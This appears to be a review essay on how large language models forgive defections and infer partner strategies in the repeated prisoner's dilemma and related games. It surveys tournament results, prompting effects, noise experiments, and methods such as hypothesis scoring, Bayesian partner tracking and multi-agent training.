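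GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, when its partner defected, and then defected in every later round. This earned it 90 points and the partner 10. If it had forgiven the defection and kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 points and the partner 82. Never forgiving was therefore the best response to this partner, which would have cooperated in rounds 2 to 10 whatever GPT-4 did.

Judging by its other games, GPT-4 probably had not worked this out. It cooperated in all ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator (ALLC), although it could have exploited that partner in the same way. Against a constant defector (ALLD), it cooperated once and then defected nine times, as it did with the partner that defected once. Grim trigger (GRIM) would have made the same moves against all three.

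Two additions to the prompt changed this pattern. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that the other player could make mistakes, it resumed cooperating after the defection. GPT-4 could therefore use a description of its partner given in the prompt, without having to infer it from the moves alone.

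A warning about mistakes is a good reason to forgive, because it makes a defection weaker evidence of exploitation. In the example above, if the slip rate were 20% instead of 5%, the probability that the partner is a reciprocator would be 0.62 after a first-round defection, not 0.29. But GPT-4 might also have taken the warning as a hint to be lenient. A model that reasoned about mistakes would still stop cooperating with a partner that kept defecting, while one that followed the hint might not.

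GPT-4 remained unforgiving when the option labels, the cover story or the length of the game changed. It also did not adjust its play to the last round or to different continuation probabilities, whereas an agent weighing the downsides of forgiveness would have.

### A hundred rounds with random partners

In 2024, Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from partner to partner. The models saw the ten most recent rounds.

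Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the partner defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 2's behavior changed abruptly around this level, resembling GRIM with more hostile partners and ALLC with friendlier ones. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and never reached full cooperation, even with a partner that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the partner never defected.

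These models adjusted their forgiveness to the partner's record, but a rule that counts recent defections could produce the same change. None of these partners responded to the model's moves, so constant defection was the best response to all of them. Llama 2 still forgave the friendlier ones as if they were reciprocators that had defected by mistake.

An agent can also appear to forgive because it misreads the game's history. When Fontana and colleagues showed Llama 2 the full history of a game against a partner that always defected, it switched to defection within about ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. When it saw only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

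### Rates of return to cooperation in the 2025 tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments with ten classic strategies, including TFT, GRIM, RANDOM and a generous tit-for-tat that forgave 10% of defections. Every player played every other, and after each of five phases the successful players gained copies while the others lost them. The main models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash; earlier runs used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A final tournament had only Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, RANDOM and a "Bayesian" program. Newer models have since superseded all five language models.

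The table shows how often each player cooperated in the round after each kind of defection. The percentages in the second column are the chance that a match ended after any given round.

| Player | Tournament | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Classic strategies, 10% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Classic strategies, 25% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
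| GPT-4o mini | RANDOM added in each phase, 10% | 23.4% | 45.1% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Final tournament, 10% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Classic strategies, 10% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Classic strategies, 25% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RANDOM added in each phase, 10% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Final tournament, 10% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
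| Claude 3 Haiku | Final tournament, 10% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| Bayesian program | Final tournament, 10% | 3.6% | 48.0% | 3.5% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros call these profiles "strategic fingerprints", and they differ greatly between models. In the final tournament, Claude 3 Haiku forgave about seven times as often as Gemini after a partner exploited it. All the players in the table cooperated in at least 98% of rounds after mutual cooperation, so they differed mainly in how they responded to defection.

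Each model's rate also varied between tournaments. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of such defections in the first tournament in the table and 47.3% in the final one, although the prompt had the same rules and the same 10% chance of ending. If the model had responded only to the previous round, the two rates should have been about equal. Its response must therefore have depended on earlier moves as well, unless the difference was due to chance, which is possible because the researchers ran each tournament only once.

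The direction of this change fits the slip-or-exploiter example. Most players in the final tournament cooperated heavily, and RANDOM soon died out, so defections more often came from partners with good records. But the rates combine all partners, so they cannot show whether GPT-4o mini judged each partner's type or only counted the partner's defections.

Gemini's prompt contained only the history of the current match, so Gemini could not have learned anything from earlier ones. This counts against Payne and Alloui-Cros's suggestion that Gemini learned to forgive RANDOM's defections when RANDOM kept returning. Forgiving RANDOM would also have lowered Gemini's score.

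The Bayesian program is a useful comparison because it actually inferred types. It kept a probability for each of TFT, GRIM, ALLC and ALLD, and played the best response to the most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven in the 10% tournament with the classic strategies and newer models. Its forgiveness rate was low because, of the four types, only ALLD defects against a partner that has always cooperated, so the program could not recognise an accidental defection.

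### What the models wrote about their partners

The models gave a reason for each move, almost 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models label a tenth of these reasons according to whether they contained a hypothesis about the opponent. About three quarters did, by the labels on which both agreed. But one labeller counted only clear claims about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reasoning based on the opponent's past moves. By the second standard, a mirroring agent that wrote "they defected, so I will defect" would count as having a hypothesis about its opponent.

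Some of the agents' stated reasons compare possible partner types. After six cooperative rounds, Gemini wrote that its partner might be an unconditional cooperator or a tit-for-tat player, and it kept cooperating because a tit-for-tat player would retaliate. In another match, after eight rounds of mutual defection, it wrote that its opponent might be defecting as a strategy or might have "become locked into mutual defection". These are the right hypotheses, but Gemini defected again without testing them.

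GPT-4o mini's reasons for forgiving seem to rely more on counting its opponent's moves. In one match, it noted that its opponent had cooperated three times and defected once, then cooperated to restore the pattern. Claude 3 Haiku forgave RANDOM to try to build a longer cooperative relationship, which RANDOM cannot provide.

The OpenAI models retaliated against 76.2% of defections when their reasons contained a hypothesis about the opponent, and never when the reasons contained none. The figures for the Gemini models were 96.6% and 84.9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros regard the OpenAI difference as strong evidence that thinking about the opponent produced the retaliation. But the labelling could explain much of that difference, because a reason for retaliating almost has to mention the opponent's defection, and one labeller counted that as a hypothesis. The share of reasons with a hypothesis also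 fell after a defection, when the partner's type matters most, from 78.5% to 70.2% for Gemini and from 87.1% to 84.6% for OpenAI.

### Partners that change strategy in mid-game

A partner can also turn from a reciprocator into an exploiter, and an agent that keeps forgiving it will lose points. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) first matched language models with 240 classical strategies. They report that the models did as well as the best of these strategies or better. They then tested the effect of a change in the partner's behavior by having it switch strategies partway through the game.

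In the paper's table, the best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adapt to the change, and people took 5.4. The abstract also reports that models rivalled or surpassed people, but according to the introduction they adapted more slowly. The paper does not name its models, and only ten people took part, so its results are weak evidence about whether models adapt faster than people.

An average of 3.7 rounds would be fast for an agent that believed its partner's type was fixed. In the slip-or-exploiter example, after 25 cooperative rounds, the agent would need to see eight defections in a row to think its partner was more likely an exploiter than a reciprocator. To react sooner, it must give recent moves more weight or allow that its partner may have changed.

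### Forgiveness without a partner to infer

How readily a model forgives when it knows almost nothing about its partner shows its default behaviour. To measure this, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, showed models from 2024 and 2025 a single previous round and asked for the next move, 50 times for each possible outcome of that round.

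When only the other player had defected in the previous round, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times out of 50 (26%). This is close to the rate for generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after a defection 1/3 of the time, but Llama had no evidence of whether the defection was a mistake.

The models differed more in how they ended a conflict. After exploiting the other player, Claude always returned to cooperation, GPT-5 did so 27 times and GPT-4o never did. Claude also cooperated after every round of mutual defection. Pal and colleagues identify its rule as a known strategy called Forgiver, but the rule punishes mistakes for too long. If one of two players using it defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. The rule also forgives exploiters too often,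 cooperating every second round against a player who always defects.

These defaults also depend on the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added that the interaction would end with a given probability after each round, Llama switched to GRIM and stopped forgiving, whether that probability was 1% or 50%. When they instead instructed each model to maximise its own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o began defecting almost constantly.

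When GPT-5 saw two previous rounds instead of one, it was willing to cooperate after a round in which only the other player had defected, provided that it had exploited that player in the round before. This makes sense if the partner is a reciprocator, because the defection was probably retaliation. De Melo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can follow this rule without identifying its partner's strategy, but unlike a single rate of forgiveness, the rule separates provoked defections from unprovoked ones.

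In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5% with changing ones. Most of the models cooperated about equally in both conditions, or more with changing partners. Qwen cooperated in every round of both, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. For most of these models, a general disposition to cooperate seems to have mattered more than the relationship with a particular partner.

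### Experiments with noise

Without noise, a partner that plays tit-for-tat never defects against an agent that has always cooperated. Experimenters therefore have to introduce mistakes to find out whether a model forgives a reciprocating partner's accidental defections.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares populations of agents with and without noise, across twelve combinations of model and prompt, and records whether aggressive or cooperative agents come to dominate. When populations started from equal groups, noise made aggressive outcomes more common in all twelve combinations. Cooperative outcomes fell from 47% to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with one prompt, but changed by only one percentage point for Claude 4.6 with another.

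This shows that noise harms cooperation, but not what the agents did wrong. Cooperative agents might have punished each other's mistakes too harshly, in which case they would need to forgive more, or they might have excused deliberate defections by aggressive agents, in which case they would need to forgive less. A population's final composition cannot distinguish between these errors, so experimenters would have to report forgiveness separately for each type of partner.

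*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) comes closer, because it tests agents against several types of opponent while random errors alter some moves. Its agents use an explicit probability model, rather than a language model, to separate accidental moves from intended ones and to learn how the opponent reacts. This inference helped against opponents that reciprocated but lowered the agents' scores against opponents they could have exploited. When both players tried to infer each other's intentions, cooperation became fragile at high levels of noise. Better inference about accidental moves might therefore help a language model playing against a scripted reciprocator but fail when two copies of the model play each other.

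Unintended defections also occur in tasks that resemble real work. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has agents act as customers and suppliers under a contract that either side can break. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' defections as deliberate but only 55.6% of suppliers', so a customer that treated every failure to deliver as exploitation would often be wrong.

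When a partner defected immediately, the agents retaliated in 89.5 to 100% of the relevant games, which made them hard to exploit. They were less reliable as partners themselves. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol defected unilaterally in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. Strong retaliation against an obvious defector is appropriate, but it doesn't show whether these agents would forgive a reliable supplier for one late delivery.

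### Apologies and attempts at repair

A partner can also provide evidence about a defection after it has happened. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes prompts in which a partner cooperates for three rounds and then defects, apologises for an earlier defection, or follows a defection with two cooperative rounds to rebuild trust. With the probabilities from the slip-or-exploiter example, and counting only the moves, the belief in a reciprocator would be 0.73 after three cooperative rounds and a defection, and 0.59 after a defection and two cooperative rounds. The attempt at repair should therefore restore some trust but not all of it.

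Like a promise, an apology is informative only if some types make it more often than others. If reciprocators apologise after 90% of their defections and exploiters after 45%, an apology doubles the odds that the partner is a reciprocator. After a defection in round 1, this would raise the probability of a reciprocator from 0.29 to 0.44, still below the threshold for forgiveness at a 90% continuation probability. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), each language-model agent decides whether to apologise after seeing the outcome of a round, and both agents see the two decisions before they choose their next moves, so an agent's words can be compared with the move that follows.

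### A trait that the partner's record adjusts

The evidence suggests that forgiveness depends mainly on the model and its prompt, and less on the partner's record. Models from the same developer can differ greatly. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 62.6% of the defections that exploited it, Claude Sonnet 4 after none in Pal and colleagues' main test, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 4.5% of all partner defections in Affonso's games. The three experiments used different partners and prompts, so these figures do not show a trend, but they do show that a single rate is a poor guide to Claude models in general.

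Some models clearly forgive certain partners more than others. The best evidence is Llama 2's threshold and the change in GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rate between tournaments. GPT-5's tolerance of retaliation suggests that newer models can also consider why a partner defected. A model could produce any of these results without inferring its partner's type. Comparing partners with the same recent moves but different histories, as described earlier, could show whether a model infers types, provided that one of the partners is a reciprocator that defects by mistake.

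## Methods for improving partner inference

A method for improving partner inference can help an agent recognise its partner's rule or act on a rule it has already recognised. An increase in points alone does not show which of these improved, or whether either did, because an agent can also earn more by switching to a fixed stance that happens to suit the partners in one experiment.

### Asking for a prediction

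The simplest method is to add a question to the prompt asking the model which move it expects from its opponent. In *Theory of Mind in Prisoner’s Dilemma with Small LLMs*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf had six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters state this prediction along with each move. Games lasted ten rounds, and the opponents included always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and three random players. The 3-billion-parameter models also played one another.

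| Model | Correct predictions | Cooperation without question | Cooperation with question | Points per round without | Points per round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 68% | 36% | 8% | 2.42 | 2.21 |
| Qwen 3B | 81% | 66% | 49% | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| Falcon 3B | 73% | 90% | 0% | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| Llama 8B | 79% | 58% | 54% | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| Qwen 7B | 63% | 69% | 74% | 2.40 | 1.96 |
| Falcon 7B | 79% | 51% | 57% | 2.52 | 2.50 |

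Qwen 3B predicted best but lost half a point per round. Falcon 3B gained points by switching to constant defection, so its predictions cannot have influenced its moves. The accuracy figures are also easy to overrate. Llama 3B predicted defection 97% of the time and was right in 68% of rounds because its opponents defected so often.

The answer format may explain some of this. The models had to write their move before their prediction, with no reasoning, so the written prediction could not inform the move.

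*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested models in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two options. The seeker wins a point by matching the hider's choice and loses one otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. In the structured version, the model wrote down the opponent's likely strategy and next move, then the best reply, before choosing. Against an opponent that models how other players learn, this raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points per 50-round match. Its score as seeker rose by 1.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

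With the same structure, Qwen2.5-32B scored between 27 and 32 fewer points per match against an opponent that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. Xie and colleagues warn that the conditions compared also differ in prompts and software. Even so, asking a model to think about its opponent does not reliably improve results on its own.

### Writing and scoring hypotheses

An agent that only predicts the next move keeps no record of which ideas about its partner have worked. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does, using GPT-4, a long-superseded model. It takes in a log of past observations, moves and rewards, and proceeds as follows:

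1. The language model writes a hypothesis about the partner's strategy in ordinary words. It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, so it can refine them.
2. For each of the five best hypotheses, the model predicts what the partner will do next.
3. The program compares each prediction with what the partner does. The result r is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the hypothesis's value V changes by 0.3 × (r − V).
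4. Once a hypothesis reaches a value of 0.7, the agent plans around it until the value drops below that level. If none qualifies, the agent uses the newest one.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 reaches 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 after successive correct predictions, so it qualifies after four. One wrong prediction always disqualifies it, because even a value of 1 falls to 0.4, and it then needs at least two more correct predictions to qualify again. In the long run, a hypothesis that is right with probability p has an average value of 2p − 1, which reaches 0.7 only if p is at least 0.85. No hypothesis about RANDOM can be right that often for long, so the agent would usually act on its latest guess.

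This scoring also differs from Bayes' rule in that a correct prediction always earns the same reward, even if every other hypothesis made it too. After four rounds of mutual cooperation, "always cooperates", "copies my last move" and "never forgives" would all have qualified. The scores give the agent no reason to prefer one of them, and the procedure includes no instruction to make a move that would distinguish them.

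Cross and colleagues tested the agent in Melting Pot, a set of small simulated worlds. In the prisoner's dilemma version, players walk around a grid and collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. The agent earned more than the other language-model agents overall and had the best score in five of the ten scenarios. Against tit-for-tat partners, it cooperated more consistently than the others and forgave enough to avoid cycles of alternating defection. When partners began by defecting, it punished them until they switched to conditional cooperation, and then cooperated with them.

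One comparison agent had the same planning system but no hypotheses, so the hypotheses probably account for much of the gain. But the highest overall score in the prisoner's dilemma went to OPRE, a reinforcement-learning system that is not a language model. Cross and colleagues suggest this is because OPRE collected resources more efficiently. Scores in this environment depend on both partner inference and skill at moving around, so they are a poor measure of either.

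The best evidence for scoring hypotheses comes from a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors. The agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it gathered information, and rose sharply once a hypothesis scored high enough to qualify. Versions of the agent without scoring and refinement did worse, especially against an opponent that always played the best reply to the agent's previous choice. Cross and colleagues did not repeat these component tests in the prisoner's dilemma.

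### From a correct prediction to a better move

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the opponent's next move knows what to play, such as paper against rock. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the better reply to either move, so even a perfect prediction of a tit-for-tat partner's next move gives the agent no reason to cooperate. The agent must also predict what the partner will do in later rounds.

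*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) reports this failure in its own version of Hypothetical Minds, which ran on GPT-4o. The game lasted ten rounds and paid each player 6 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 10. Against a tit-for-tat program that always defected in round 10, the agent defected for the immediate gain and became stuck in mutual defection. Cooperating in every round against this program would earn 54 points, while always defecting would earn 28.

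Their remedy, Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds two steps. After each round, the agent calculates its regret, which is the difference between what it earned and the most it could have earned if the partner's move had stayed the same. It then scores possible policies as

score = (1 − λ) × expected payoff − λ × regret,

where λ sets how much weight regret receives. The agent keeps a policy that brings steady gains and otherwise tries another, or asks the language model for a new one.

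In the matches that Liu and colleagues display, the older agent stayed in mutual defection while the new one chose to cooperate and restored mutual cooperation. The regret formula cannot explain this improvement, however:

| | Partner cooperated | Partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperated** | Regret 4 | Regret 2 |
| **Agent defected** | Regret 0 | Regret 0 |

By this measure, an agent regrets every round in which it cooperates and no others. When λ is one half and the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperation scores 1 and defection scores 5. An agent that applied the formula one round at a time would stay in the loop, so the recovery must come from something that takes later rounds into account, perhaps GPT-4o's own review of past rounds. That would fit Jung and colleagues' finding that a one-sentence reminder about long-run totals made Qwen3-8B more cooperative.

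Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that their procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium if the partner's strategy is stationary and the true model is among the hypotheses. But the policy in the proof maximises the payoff against the partner's predicted move. In the prisoner's dilemma, that policy always defects, even against tit-for-tat.

The overall results were mixed. The new agent scored highest against tit-for-tat, ALLD and Surrender, a partner that opens with defection and cooperates for ever once the agent defects in return. Constant defection is the best response to both ALLD and Surrender, so success against them requires no inference. Plain GPT-4o, with no added modules, scored highest against GRIM and two language-model partners. Each result is an average of only five games.

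Cross and colleagues' agent did well against tit-for-tat, but Liu and colleagues' version did badly. The two agents used different models and played different games, and Cross and colleagues' agent wrote a high-level plan before acting. A plan such as "cooperate to keep this partner cooperating" accounts for later rounds, while a reply to the next predicted move does not.

### Tracking beliefs outside the language model

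A language model may use a correct belief well even if it cannot form one. Xie and colleagues tested these abilities separately in GPT-5.4. In their game, the useful hidden quantity is the opponent's estimate of what the model will do next. When GPT-5.4 had to infer this estimate from the history, its root-mean-square error was 16 percentage points, compared with 11 for always answering 50%. Asking it to report the estimate before forecasting the opponent's moves did not reliably improve the forecasts. But when the researchers supplied the true estimate, its choices matched the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67%.

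Sobotka and colleagues found that writing beliefs into the prompt did not consistently raise payoffs, but their open-weight models had to answer without reasoning. A separate program that tracks the partner could still help a model that can reason. Two recent agents show how such a program might work, though neither is a language model or has been connected to one.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, call their agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff fully and its partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is the same type of agent:

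utility = own payoff + belief × partner's payoff.

In one game, a player can keep its money or pay 1 to give the other player 3. A Bayesian Reciprocator gives if 3 × its belief is greater than 1, which means its belief must be above one third. Its belief starts at one half, and it updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and does not know Alice's type. She could also be selfish, valuing only her own payoff, or altruistic, valuing both payoffs equally whatever Bob does. With an error rate of 2.5%, Bob's beliefs would be:

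| What Bob has seen | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Alice gives | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Alice keeps | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| Alice keeps after Bob kept | 66% | 1% | 33% |
| Alice gives after Bob kept | 5% | 93% | 2% |

The program treats a refusal as evidence of selfishness only if a reciprocator would have given in the same position. To judge this, it uses the history they have both seen to estimate what Alice believes about Bob. If Bob keeps by accident and Alice keeps in reply, he still thinks she is probably a reciprocator and gives at his next turn. Her estimate of the probability that he is a reciprocator then rises from 5% to 50%, and she resumes giving, which ends a cycle that two tit-for-tat players would have continued.

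In the last row, Bob stops giving once he is nearly sure that Alice is altruistic, because he cares only about partners of his own type. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore exploits partners it recognises as unconditional cooperators.

In simulations, the agent often identified selfish partners after a few interactions but took longer to distinguish altruists (ALLC) from reciprocators, because both begin by cooperating. It learned faster when it could watch its partner deal with others, since an altruist keeps giving even to players known to be selfish. Watching also lets the agent tell the two types apart without risking a defection itself.

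Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also let populations evolve in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against ALLC, ALLD, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, extortionate strategies and others. It became the most common strategy under most of the conditions they tried. The simple cooperative strategies broke down when errors affected more than 10% of moves, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still prevailed at error rates two to three times as high. It forgave more as it became surer of its partner, as the slip-or-exploiter calculation implies it should.

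This is good evidence that inference can improve both moves and payoffs, but the agent was helped by starting with every competing type on its list. The competition therefore did not test how it would treat an unfamiliar type.

*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) tracks four partner types: cooperator, reciprocator, exploiter and random. In active inference, an agent infers the hidden causes of what it observes and chooses plans by a single score based on those inferences. In each round of the paper's trust game, the agent has 10 points and invests between 0 and 5 of them. It gains half a point for every point invested if the partner cooperates, and loses the investment if the partner defects.

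Each partner also has a changing attitude towards the agent, which rises with investment and falls when the agent withholds it. Type and attitude together set the probability of cooperation:

| Partner's attitude | Cooperator | Reciprocator | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 95% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Neutral | 80% | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| Hostile | 55% | 30% | 10% | 35% |

For the current round only, investing has the higher expected payoff if the partner cooperates more than two thirds of the time. By this rule, the agent should invest with a trusting exploiter but not with a hostile cooperator, so the partner's type alone does not determine whether to invest. The types are also hard to tell apart. A cooperative move from a trusting partner gives only 0.08 bits of evidence that it is a cooperator rather than a reciprocator.

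Shah and Pashea added a confidence level for each partner, which rises when the agent predicts that partner's response better than chance. Higher confidence makes the agent commit more firmly to the plan it already prefers, but does not change its beliefs. The agent can be as confident about a partner that reliably defects as about one that reliably cooperates.

When the agent could choose its partners, confidence made its choices more decisive. The gain in payoff was small (2,003 points against 1,967) and could have been due to chance, and the agent still chose exploiters about as often. In a second experiment, where one partner abruptly turned hostile, the confident agent earned 58 points more and identified types and attitudes about 16 percentage points more accurately. Shah and Pashea attribute the gain in accuracy to the agent's different choices, which gave it different evidence.

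The scripted partners used exactly the probabilities in the agent's model, so these results do not show how the agent would cope with a type it had not been given, or with a familiar type that behaved a little differently.

### Training against varied partners

Researchers can train an agent on many partners and let it learn to recognise them from the history, instead of supplying a list of types. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, did this with small recurrent neural networks, not language models. The networks read a game one round at a time. Each played half its 100-round games against another learning network and half against partners that followed a random rule. The rule had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The network was not told which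 kind of partner it faced.

In one of the two training methods, the network learns to predict moves and rewards. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds for each option and favours the one that earns more. The simulation includes the partner's later replies, which an agent ignores if it predicts only the next move.

After training on random partners alone, the network adapted within a game to each of several fixed strategies and approached the best response. Training with both random partners and other learning networks led the learning networks to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues removed the random partners, or told the network who its partner was, the learning networks ended in mutual defection. Having to infer the partner's identity therefore helped produce cooperation.

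Weis and colleagues explain this result through extortion. A network that looks for the best response will cooperate with an extortioner. They froze such a network and trained a new one against it, and the new one learned to extort it. Two extortionate networks then pushed each other towards cooperation. This step was less stable with the second training method, where some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

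Better inference made the networks easier to exploit. The study's only evidence that a network identified its partner is the network's moves and payoffs. The random partners cover every rule based only on the previous round, with tit-for-tat and GRIM as extreme cases. They do not include partners with a longer memory, such as tit-for-two-tats.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models in the prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. They left out the prisoner's dilemma's name and labelled its moves A and B to keep the models from recalling what they had read about it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each copy maximised its own reward, several open-weight models moved towards defection in all three games.

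Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how strongly training reinforces each move. An *advantage* is how much better a move turned out than the agent could have expected. Leaving out the discounting of future rewards, the adjusted value is

agent's advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of the agent's earlier advantages,

where β sets the strength of the second term. Suppose cooperating now gives the partner an advantage of 1.5, and β is 1. If the agent has recently done badly, with earlier advantages adding up to −2, the second term is −3 and training discourages cooperation. If they add up to +2, the term is +3 and training encourages it.

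Piche and colleagues report that training produced models that cooperated while resisting exploitation. When they froze one trained model and trained a new, purely self-interested agent against it, the new agent failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate. GPT-OSS-120B, run with little reasoning, cooperated too readily and was exploited by greedy agents.

An opponent that trains specifically to find weaknesses is a demanding test of robustness but not of type inference, because the training formula rewards the agent for responding to how well it has been doing, and a mirroring agent does much the same. The training partners were current and earlier versions of the same model, so the agent had little reason to learn to distinguish, for example, ALLC from GRIM.

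Xie and colleagues' experiments show that training on moves or rewards can transfer poorly. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate good moves in hide-and-seek, its score as hider against one training opponent rose from −14.4 to −1.2 per match, but it scored −14.7 against GPT-5.4, which was not a training opponent. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, scored between 33 and 38 against an opponent that repeats winning moves but lost to GPT-5.4 in both roles. A related model that had learned to write out its reasoning steps played better after training, but its forecasts were still worse than always answering 50%.

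Training directly on the opponent's true probabilities worked better. It reduced Qwen's typical error from 28 percentage points to 10 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings. Removing that description from the prompt in a later test raised the error from 11 points to 23, so the model had learned more about calculating probabilities from a stated type than about inferring the type.

Xie and colleagues then left the description out of half the training examples. When tested without a description, the model's typical error was now 18 percentage points, compared with 22 for a model given the same amount of extra training with the description always present. Forecasts improved for the two more sophisticated kinds of learning opponent but worsened for the simplest kind. This is the clearest evidence here that training can improve a language model's inference itself, though the test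 used recorded games and did not measure whether the model played better.

Applying this method to the prisoner's dilemma would require a different training target. In hide-and-seek, the probability of the opponent's next move is enough to choose a reply. Against a reciprocator, the model must estimate at least how likely the partner is to cooperate next round if the agent cooperates now, and how likely if the agent defects. Researchers could calculate both probabilities exactly for scripted partners like those of Weis and colleagues, and could hold partners with longer memories out of training to test whether the model had learned to infer unfamiliar rules.
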